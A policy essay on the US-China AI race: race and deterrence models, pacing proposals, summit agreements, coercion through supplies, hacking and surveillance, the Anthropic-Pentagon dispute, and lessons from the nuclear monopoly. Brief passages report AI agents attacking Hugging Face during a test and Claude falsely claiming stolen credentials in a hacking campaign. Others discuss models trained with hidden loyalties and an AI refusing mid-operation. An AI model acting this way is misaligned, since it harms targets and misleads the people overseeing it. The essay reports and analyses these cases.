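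They conclude that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A government then does better to hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. The threshold is this low because a lone racer gets so little. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a government would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would hold back. If it were worth 12, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do.

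Trust can fail even when everyone fears the technology. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. An agreement would change that decision only if it brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent. Katzke and Futerman hope verification can achieve this, because they expect a superintelligence project to look clearly different from civilian AI, which would make cheating easier to detect. That expectation was more plausible in 2024 than it is now that laboratories use general-purpose models both to serve customers and to do research.

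Their argument applies to a race for decisive superiority, not to every kind of lead. They say the United States could keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. If AI improves military power gradually and rivals can follow, there is less reason for a desperate race or a preventive attack.

### RAND's model of the choice to accelerate

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, leave open which game two countries racing to build AGI are playing. In their model, each country chooses either a baseline pace or a faster one that gives less attention to safety. The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x.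 If either accelerates, both lose an amount, c, for the extra risk of a catastrophe.

Accelerating is always the better choice if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, this gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16. The table shows what one country can expect at two levels of risk.

| Shared cost (c) | Neither accelerates | It accelerates alone | Only its rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
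|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 66 | 34 | 50 |
| 25 | 60 | 51 | 19 | 35 |

When the cost is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 when they could have had 60. When the cost is 25, neither wants to accelerate unless it expects the other to. An agreement can then last, provided each side can see the other keeping to it.

In another version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier if AGI seems far away. Suppose the shared cost is 10, so the gain from accelerating exceeds it by 6. If the chance of AGI in each round is 10 per cent, restraint requires that a country earn only about 0.7 more per round at the baseline pace than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn 6 more. Agreements may therefore be hardest to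 reach when governments begin to believe AGI is close, which is also when they would most want one.

Abraham and colleagues treat the prize and the risk as separate quantities, which they list among their model's limits. Katzke and Futerman think the two rise together, since an AI powerful enough to defeat every army is also the most dangerous one to lose control of. If the shared cost is a fixed share of the prize, A − B, the size of the prize cancels out of the condition. With x at 0.3, countries then accelerate if they expect the shared cost to be less than 20 per cent of the prize. So AGI's value alone doesn't settle whether to race for it. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

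The payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* and in RAND's first model don't include a separate choice for the losing country to attack before the race ends, although the RAND team counts great-power conflict among the risks in c. If the losing country could attack, the leading country would have to worry about getting too far ahead as well as about losing.

### Preparing to ride it out

Another RAND proposal, Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), is meant to make the race less dangerous without deciding who should win it or how fast it should go. Frelinger and Mueller argue that believing the first mover will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself a serious danger. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. An enemy would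 then gain less from attacking American data centres, and Americans would have less reason to panic if China reached AGI first.

This conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues want the largest AI projects to remain vulnerable, to deter anyone from seeking dominance. Frelinger and Mueller want AI infrastructure to survive an attack, so that rivals have little to gain by attacking it. Both draw on the Cold War, when missile submarines that could survive a first strike made the superpowers less likely to launch one. But those submarines protected a country's ability to retaliate, while a fortified data centre could protect its ability to pull ahead. Resilience therefore reassures a rival only if that rival doesn't expect the protected project to give its owner a decisive advantage. A rival that does expect this may attack before the defences are finished.

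Rideout seems the safer choice if AI advances gradually, because then neither side needs to stop the other's projects to survive. MAIM fits the case in which one project could decide everything, but that is also where a mistake would do the most damage. Frelinger and Mueller's approach has the practical advantage that Washington can start on it without Beijing's agreement.

### How China describes the American lead

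Chinese officials describe American technology policy mainly as an effort to hold their country down. In March 2023 Xi told members of a national advisory body that Western countries, led by the United States, were containing, encircling and suppressing China. In its Global AI Governance Initiative, published that October, China opposed using technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains and forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development. Premier Li Qiang warned at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

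Chinese defence documents and strategic writing suggest that Beijing would see a decisive American lead as a threat to the nuclear balance rather than as ordinary competition. China's 2019 defence white paper warned of technological surprise and a growing generation gap between China's forces and the most advanced ones. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, Beijing urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage, because doing so could lead to miscalculation and upset the strategic balance. Chinese strategists also write about "asymmetric strategic stability", which, as Katzke and Futerman explain, depends on both sides remaining vulnerable.

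DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had been the embargo on advanced chips, never money. American officials could cite his remark as proof that the export controls work, and Chinese officials could cite it as proof of the harm they do.

Diplomatic papers aren't a reliable guide to what leaders say in private. China also wants support from countries that resent American restrictions, and its armed forces are developing their own AI weapons. But China has complained consistently for years about efforts to suppress it, and this matters for deterrence because a government that believes there is a plan to suppress it will see little value in waiting.

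So far Beijing has responded by trying to improve its prospects without a war. It has invested in its own chips and, as the Associated Press noted in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), restricted rare-earth exports in 2025 in reply to American tariffs. This is reassuring, because a country that expects to catch up has little reason to gamble on a preventive attack, and Beijing can reasonably expect to catch up while Chinese models are four to nine months behind. The danger would be greatest if the American lead were growing fast enough to frighten China but were still small enough for an attack to reverse it. The United States would have to pass through that period to extend its lead from months to years.

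### The lead as a safety margin

A lead can also give the leader time for safety work and leverage in talks with Beijing, as Amodei and Anthropic have argued. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* makes the same case from outside the AI companies. A rival might also find a lead less frightening if it could see the leader slowing down.

Amodei built his September 2026 proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, around this idea. Amodei had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He changed his mind for two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Pacing, in his sense, doesn't mean halting training. It means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and giving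 outsiders enough time to check. He proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to this by itself.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
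3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side complies.

According to Bauschard, Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more than that, China could pull ahead and dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

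Amodei says even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the lead is only about four to nine months. If American laboratories worked at half speed and Chinese ones didn't slow down, a seven-month lead would be gone after 14 months, and American progress would have been delayed by seven months. To delay it by a year or two, democracies would need either a much larger lead or an agreement with China. This calculation understates the possible delay a little, because slower American releases would give Chinese developers less to distil, but nobody knows how much that would slow them.

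### Too much caution, or too little?

Some replies argue that the United States can be more cautious than Amodei allows. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage is not a few months' lead in research but compute, which Parrack puts at nine times China's. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart and could do research about 1.9 times as fast with models of equal ability. These figures imply that research speed grows with roughly the square root of compute. At that rate, an American laboratory that gave up half its research compute would still have 1.75 times as much as its Chinese counterpart and work about a third faster.

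Parrack adds that the United States could use the chips it saved to run more AI in the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces. If China spent half its compute on research and the United States matched that amount, America would have about 17 times as much left over as China: (9 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5. With the Federal Reserve's ratio of 5.3 to one, it would have 9.6 times as much, which is still a large advantage. Both figures assume that the export controls hold and that American laboratories don't all do the same research. Parrack also discusses the objection that China could pool its chips in one project while American companies kept theirs apart.

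Going slower may set a country back less than it seems. OpenAI has lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and Parrack thinks a steadier pace could avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give laboratories time to protect their models from theft, which could suddenly erase the lead. In RAND's repeated game, these benefits would raise countries' payoffs at the baseline pace and make restraint easier. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by only 1 or 2 per cent. That estimate covers measures much milder than a cap on research, so it is little guide to the effect of serious pacing. The essay also points out that Pause AI, a campaign group that wants to stop development, is mainly seeking an international pause under a treaty that includes China.

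Other critics distrust the proposal because it comes from the AI industry. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman and Elon Musk welcomed the proposal. Their support makes agreement among companies more likely, but it will not reassure anyone who suspects that the leading firms want to protect their position. Outside evaluators partly answer this objection, as long as the companies can't choose or dismiss them.

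Bauschard, by contrast, asks why China should be the limit at all. He says Amodei describes AI as hard to control in America but assumes China could use it as an obedient weapon. This is a little unfair, because Amodei says Chinese projects would run the same alignment risks, and he fears what would follow if China avoided those risks. But if Chinese laboratories are as likely to lose control as American ones, Beijing has its own reason to slow down, and the case for Amodei's third step is stronger than the limit suggests.

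The strongest resistance to slowing down comes from Washington. At his November meeting with Xi, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). This exchange suggests that Beijing is not the only obstacle to an agreement. Xi's position also suits China's interests, since China is behind and a general slowdown would give it time to catch up.

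### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Before their September summit in Washington, *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) urged the two governments to define urgent safety concerns, share AI research and explore pacing. At the summit, the governments took the more modest steps of agreeing to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, ABC News reported.

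The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred name for AI. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither side had explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each would have to tell the other. The channel could still be useful if, for example, a runaway American AI agent broke into a Chinese network and Beijing had to decide within hours whether it was under attack. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

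The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 statement by Xi and President Joe Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a list that a machine has drawn up, and neither side could easily check what the other's officers do.

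*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) also describes an agreement on minimum safety guardrails, and says the leaders discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo is a news aggregator, so this needs better confirmation. The Chinese state news agency headlined its account *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Xi said the two countries must "manage differences", but that they left their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

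Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) count the new chip restrictions among the threats to the détente. Analysts in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) think Trump gained little from the three summits. The incident channel could keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. It would do much less to stop a deliberate preventive attack, because none of the reported terms limits how far either side can pull ahead or lets either side inspect the other's laboratories.

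## How could the leading side use AI to coerce others?

The leading side could coerce others by cutting off supplies they depend on, by threatening systems it has hacked, or by using AI to police a population. All three use abilities that also help with deterrence. A model that finds flaws in a power grid can help the grid's operators fix them, or help another government threaten a blackout. The United States and China have both restricted supplies to pressure other countries, so a democratic lead doesn't remove the danger.

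### Cutting off supplies

A threat to cut off supplies works only on a country that still receives them, so Washington can't get much leverage from the advanced chips it already withholds from China.

The United States had the better AI models throughout 2025, but it still had to bargain with China, and both countries used other supplies as leverage. In April, after Trump raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May. Washington responded by blocking sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted the block in July after Beijing agreed to release more rare earths. In October China announced much wider controls, then suspended them for a year in a truce under which Washington suspended an extension of its export blacklist.

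Cutting off access to a cloud service or an AI model would hurt sooner than cutting off chip sales. A country that can't buy new chips can use its old ones for years, while a company that reaches a model over the internet can lose it within minutes. Open-weight models are the exception, because nobody can take back a file that users have downloaded. China's practice of releasing models openly therefore gives Beijing less of this leverage, although users still need chips or a cloud service to run them.

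The United States has already put similar pressure on a country it was helping. In March 2025, after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky argued in the Oval Office, Washington stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine and suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images bought through an American government programme. It resumed intelligence sharing about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. If a country's air defences relied on an American AI model, the United States could apply the same pressure by cutting off access to it.

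### When dependence gives leverage

In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model a dominant country that can threaten to withhold what others buy from it. A customer gives in only if meeting the demand would hurt it less than losing the supplier. The supplier's power therefore depends on how good the alternatives are, and it rises steeply as the supplier approaches a monopoly. The economists stress the difference between controlling 85 and 95 per cent of an input, because the extra 10 per cent available from other suppliers can give a medium-sized economy a workable alternative.

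A simple version of the mathematics shows why. If a supplier provides a share s of some input, losing it multiplies the customer's cost of that input by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ measures how easily the customer can switch to other suppliers. The table uses invented values of 2 for an input that is hard to replace and 5 for one that is easier to replace.

| Supplier's share | Cost after a cut-off, hard to replace | Cost after a cut-off, easier to replace |
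|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as high | 1.2 times |
| 85% | 6.7 times | 1.6 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 2.1 times |

If the materials were hard to replace, the cost would rise tenfold at 90 per cent, which is roughly China's share of rare-earth refining. AI could produce similar dependence. Clayton and colleagues use payment systems as their main example, because a system that everyone uses works better and leaves its rivals too small to be good substitutes. Large AI providers also benefit from scale because they can spread the cost of training a model over more customers.

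Customers can switch suppliers more easily if they have time. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat near disputed islands, and Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan largely stopped for about two months. Beijing denied ordering an embargo. Japan released the captain within weeks, but then helped finance Lynas, an Australian mining company, and over the next decade cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent. If the stoppage was meant as pressure, it may have worked quickly, but it also reduced China's future leverage over Japan.

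Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can preserve its power by committing to use threats sparingly, because customers who feel safe have less reason to pay for substitutes. Governments may find this advice hard to follow, since a president can win a concession today and leave the consequences to a successor. The theory also assumes that only one country can make threats, but the United States and China can each retaliate, which makes both more cautious with each other than with smaller countries.

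### Threatening infrastructure from the inside

A government that has secretly broken into another country's power or water systems can threaten to disrupt them in a crisis. In February 2024 American security agencies and their foreign partners warned that a Chinese state hacking group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the hackers were preparing to cause disruption during a conflict, because many of the targets had little value for spying.

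China publicly denied responsibility for the intrusions. But the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked them to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission and a warning. In 2019 the New York Times reported a similar American operation, in which hackers had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning to Moscow. Trump called the story untrue.

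AI could let the same number of hackers keep access to far more networks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen login details that didn't work. The campaign was for espionage, but hackers who can read a system's files can sometimes also shut it down.

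Hacking a rival's networks is an awkward way to coerce it because a threat that reveals the hackers' access also helps the target remove it, as with other secret cyberweapons. The attacker can partly solve this by revealing one point of access and hinting at many more, and better AI makes the hint more believable. But defenders with equally good AI could search all their networks and find out whether the hint was true.

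### Replacing the people who carry out orders

Dictators need many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people may refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, an elite commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup soon collapsed. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against protesters in Beijing and went to prison for it, but other officers took his place.

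In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argues that AI could remove this limit on repression. Suppose a crackdown needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.95 to the 20th power, or about 36 per cent. If machines carry out most of the crackdown and only two commanders have to agree, the chance is about 90 per cent. In practice, refusals spread because soldiers watch what their colleagues do, so large forces may be even less reliable than this calculation suggests.

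Amodei worries about four uses of AI: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice to a ruler. A powerful system could read a country's electronic communications and list everyone who disagreed with the government, including people who had never said so openly. Drones could then follow them. Amodei also points out that equally matched states could each use AI to repress their own people. A balance of power might protect governments from one another, but it would not protect citizens who had no powerful AI of their own.

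The best-documented case is Xinjiang, in western China. Anthropic describes police there combining facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. A police system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform collects such information and flags people for investigation. According to a classified bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, the system flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the official term for the internment camps, and criminally detained 706. Chinese officials called the leaked documents fabrications.

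Xinjiang also shows how much repression still depends on people. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted more than 90,000 new police and security jobs that the region advertised in the year to July 2017. The software helped officers decide whom to detain, but officers made the arrests, staffed the checkpoints and guarded the camps. Today's language models could take over much of the reading and sorting. Fully automated repression is still a forecast, because replacing the guards would require large numbers of reliable robots.

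### How surveillance technology spreads

Authoritarian governments can also buy these tools. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on 1,636 deals for facial recognition and related technology between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies bought disproportionately from China, while American sales showed no clear political pattern.

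Strong democracies bought more surveillance AI, averaging 18.2 deals each, compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies. But China accounted for only 9 per cent of the strong democracies' deals and 26 per cent of the others'. The data come from company announcements, which could understate American sales to repressive governments if sellers were embarrassed to announce them. Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they left the United States out.

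They also found that autocracies and weak democracies bought more Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest, and purchases showed no sign of rising beforehand. This suggests that unrest led to the purchases. Democratic institutions weakened in the same years, but the technology may not have been the cause, because a government frightened by unrest could buy surveillance AI and attack the courts at the same time. In mature democracies, purchases of Chinese systems did not coincide with weaker elections.

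A more recent study of surveillance in 11 African countries, by the Institute of Development Studies in Britain, found Chinese suppliers in all of them, the South China Morning Post reports. Governments had bought the systems for public safety but frequently used them against opponents, peaceful dissidents and human rights activists. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that Huawei technicians had helped Ugandan police read the messages of the opposition politician Bobi Wine, but Huawei denied it.

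In these cases, the buyers want Chinese technology to use on their own citizens, so Beijing doesn't have to force it on them. China may still gain leverage over them, because a ruler who relies on a Chinese company to maintain a surveillance network will hesitate to offend Beijing.

### Can democracies be trusted with the same tools?

Amodei, whose company sells AI to governments, ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying group, followed by democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He says democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic opponents.

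He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons and strategic advice from AI under strict safeguards, because both have legitimate defensive uses. His main fear is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests oversight from outside the executive branch and stronger civil liberties laws, possibly including a constitutional amendment. He notes that the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the constitution, and that AI could now transcribe and analyse them all. He also wants AI companies to promise publicly not to stockpile weapons or use their products for propaganda.

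These limits mainly protect a democracy's own citizens. Amodei also wants democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which foreign governments would reasonably regard as coercion. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that some critics accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to limit competition, while others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract.

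### Anthropic against the Pentagon

That contract led to a dispute over who decides how the military may use AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Talks collapsed in late February 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology within six months, Tom's Hardware reports.

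Pentagon officials said that they already prohibited both uses and that a private company couldn't dictate how the military used its systems, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. The second point is strong, because voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. A promise to follow the law also protects people less when the law doesn't yet address what the technology can do, as in Amodei's example of public conversations.

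The government could simply have bought from another company, but Hegseth also tried to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. This put an American firm under the kind of economic pressure that Washington usually applies to foreign ones. In August Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco struck down one of two designations and blocked the wider bans. She accepted that the department could choose its own supplier, but ruled for Anthropic on its free speech, due process and administrative law claims, according to MeriTalk, a publication on government technology. She found that officials had acted from a "desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" (Fortune, 2026).

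A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important military operation to fail (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October. Morse thinks the full court will probably grant one, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

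### Could a small group use AI to seize power?

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, examined this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three main risks, which could apply even in an established democracy:

- A head of government could deploy military or police AI that was loyal to that person instead of the law.
- A developer could train a model with a secret loyalty, which would spread as other organisations adopted the model and used it to build new ones.
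- A few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack opponents or design weapons.

They recommend programming AI to refuse to help with a coup, testing models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions access to the strongest systems. Nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup, so their case rests on reasoning about future systems. The first recommendation also exposes a problem in the dispute over Claude. An AI that refused an illegal order would be acting as the Moscow commandos did in 1991, but a military that can't predict when its AI will refuse has reason to worry that it will fail in battle. Clear rules about refusals, which courts and legislators could inspect, would help prevent coups and make the AI more predictable in battle.

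Secrecy creates another conflict, because limiting access to a laboratory's best models makes them harder for Chinese spies to steal but also gives a few insiders abilities that nobody else can match. The measures that would help an American lead last could therefore make it more dangerous to Americans.

### How well do elections, courts and the press work?

The usual reply is that democracies are safer holders of power because voters, judges and journalists can stop abuses. The Anthropic case partly supports this. An American company refused its own government, criticised it publicly, sued it and won in one court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company doing the same. But Anthropic lost in another court and says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, which may discourage other companies from refusing.

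Broader evidence on American institutions is worrying. *Democracy Report 2026* (Marina Nord, David Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that the United States had lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its measure of how well the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. Freedom of expression and the media fell to its lowest level in 60 years, as did civil rights. The report found that elections remained stable "for now".

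The United States' overall democracy score fell by 24 per cent in a year, taking it from 20th to 51st of 179 countries, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year*, a summary of the findings. These scores combine the judgements of many experts, so they are less exact than they look. China still ranks among the lowest countries, and Americans can still vote their government out. The decline matters for AI because a president's control of surveillance systems and drones depends heavily on what Congress will investigate or forbid. Nord and colleagues found that legislative oversight of the executive weakened more in the United States in 2025 than in any other country.

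### Why allies worry about depending on America

American elections and courts do even less to protect foreigners. In 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported that Khan then lost access to a Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative, as Clayton and colleagues would predict.

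Replacing AI would be much harder. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) found that Europe hosts only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are six to 12 months behind the frontier. The paper warns that the European Union may have to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic marginalisation. Europe has some leverage, especially through ASML's lithography machines, but the paper judges that its influence is limited.

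Anthropic, by contrast, wants Washington to promote American AI around the world and to lock in American infrastructure before Chinese suppliers establish themselves. That would strengthen the United States against China, but it would also make allies easier to pressure. Allies could protect themselves without matching American laboratories. In the earlier example, lowering a supplier's share from 95 to 85 per cent reduced the damage from a cut-off by two-thirds. A European government might only need enough chips to run open-weight models for its hospitals, power grid and armed forces in an emergency. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the government would have to check them for hidden flaws.

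Without assured access to American AI, an ally may hesitate to build it into its air defences, and the coalition would lose some of the military benefit that its lead is supposed to provide. Washington could reassure its allies by guaranteeing their access in treaties or by letting them run American models on computers they control, though sharing models this way would increase the risk of theft.

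## What did earlier technological leads deter?

Earlier technological leads seldom stopped rivals from challenging the leader, though they may have limited how far the rivals went. The clearest case is the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted from July 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949. The United States had already used the bomb twice, but Soviet forces still cut the land routes to the western half of Berlin in June 1948.

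### The nuclear monopoly

At first only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had few of them and limited means to use them. It had two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a chapter of Paul Avey's book *Tempting Fate*. Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and a crew of 39 needed almost two days to assemble one weapon. General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command in late 1948 and ordered a simulated attack. In 303 practice runs the typical miss was about three kilometres, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy its target.

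The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, and American planners thought it could overrun continental Europe in six months or less. The United States led in atomic bombs but had fewer ground troops, much as it is now ahead in chips and behind in drones.

For three years Stalin mostly gave way. Soviet troops stayed in Iran past their deadline in 1946, then left within months. Moscow asked for a share of control over the Turkish Straits and dropped the request when Turkey refused with American and British support. Stalin also held back the Communist parties of Greece, France and Italy. Avey attributes this caution partly to the American atomic bomb.

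The Berlin blockade was an attempt to compel the Western powers to abandon their plans for a separate West German state, and the American atomic monopoly didn't deter Stalin from trying it. But he chose an isolated city and made few preparations for a wider war. When American and British aircraft began supplying Berlin, Soviet forces did not shoot them down. President Truman also sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, although they weren't fitted to carry atomic bombs. In May 1949 Stalin lifted the blockade without getting what he wanted.

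So the monopoly failed to deter the blockade but may have helped deter an attack on the airlift. Avey concedes there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. They had other reasons to avoid a war. Their country had lost more than 20 million people, and by 1947 Stalin had cut the Red Army from 12 million to a little over 3 million. *Sword and Shield*, a set of university course notes, adds that State Department officials knew the Soviet economy was in serious trouble and so thought aggression very unlikely.

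The same uncertainty surrounds an earlier decision. On 16 August 1945, a week after the bombing of Nagasaki, Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in northern Japan. Truman refused, and on 27 August the Soviet command forbade its forces to send any ship or plane towards the island of Hokkaido. The Wilson Center's *Did Hiroshima Save Japan From Soviet Occupation?* acknowledges that fear of the bomb is the most obvious explanation, and Stalin may also have wanted to protect the territory his allies had already promised him, the Kuril Islands and southern Sakhalin.

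### How quickly the Soviet Union caught up

American forecasters badly misjudged how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, gave three different estimates in the autumn of 1945, the longest of them 15 to 20 years. In September 1948 the CIA predicted that the first Soviet test would probably come in mid-1953, but it came 11 months after the forecast. The historian Michael Gordin collects these forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* and finds that people with more access to secrets tended to make worse guesses.

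Groves relied partly on a choke point in uranium. A trust he controlled held 97 per cent of the world's known supply, and the shortage did slow the Soviet project. But uranium turned out to be fairly common once people looked for it. Soviet spies inside the American project also supplied important details, and Stalin could take labour, money and machinery from a hungry population in a way Groves had not imagined.

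Washington also counts on a choke point in chips, and theft and a determined government could again shorten its lead. The parallel is limited, though, because Soviet prospectors could find uranium in Central Asia, while Chinese engineers have to build an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from thousands of parts that few firms know how to make.

### Counting nuclear threats

Political scientists have also looked for a pattern across many crises. Most of their work measures compellence, so it provides evidence on whether a lead lets a state make demands, but little on whether it prevents attacks.

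In *Standoffs*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2017) studied 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force. Some threats came from several states together, so there were 242 pairs of challenger and target. They counted a threat as successful only if the target met every demand and the challenger didn't have to use force. Nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 20 per cent of the time and other challengers 32 per cent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 per cent, compared with 33 per cent in all other cases.

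After Sechser and Fuhrmann allowed for the stakes, the balance of conventional forces and other factors, the difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers in how often their demands succeeded was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that nuclear weapons do almost nothing to help a demand succeed, because using them would harm the challenger far more than getting what it demanded would benefit it. In 1968, for example, North Korea, which had no nuclear weapons, seized the American spy ship Pueblo and ignored Washington's threats.

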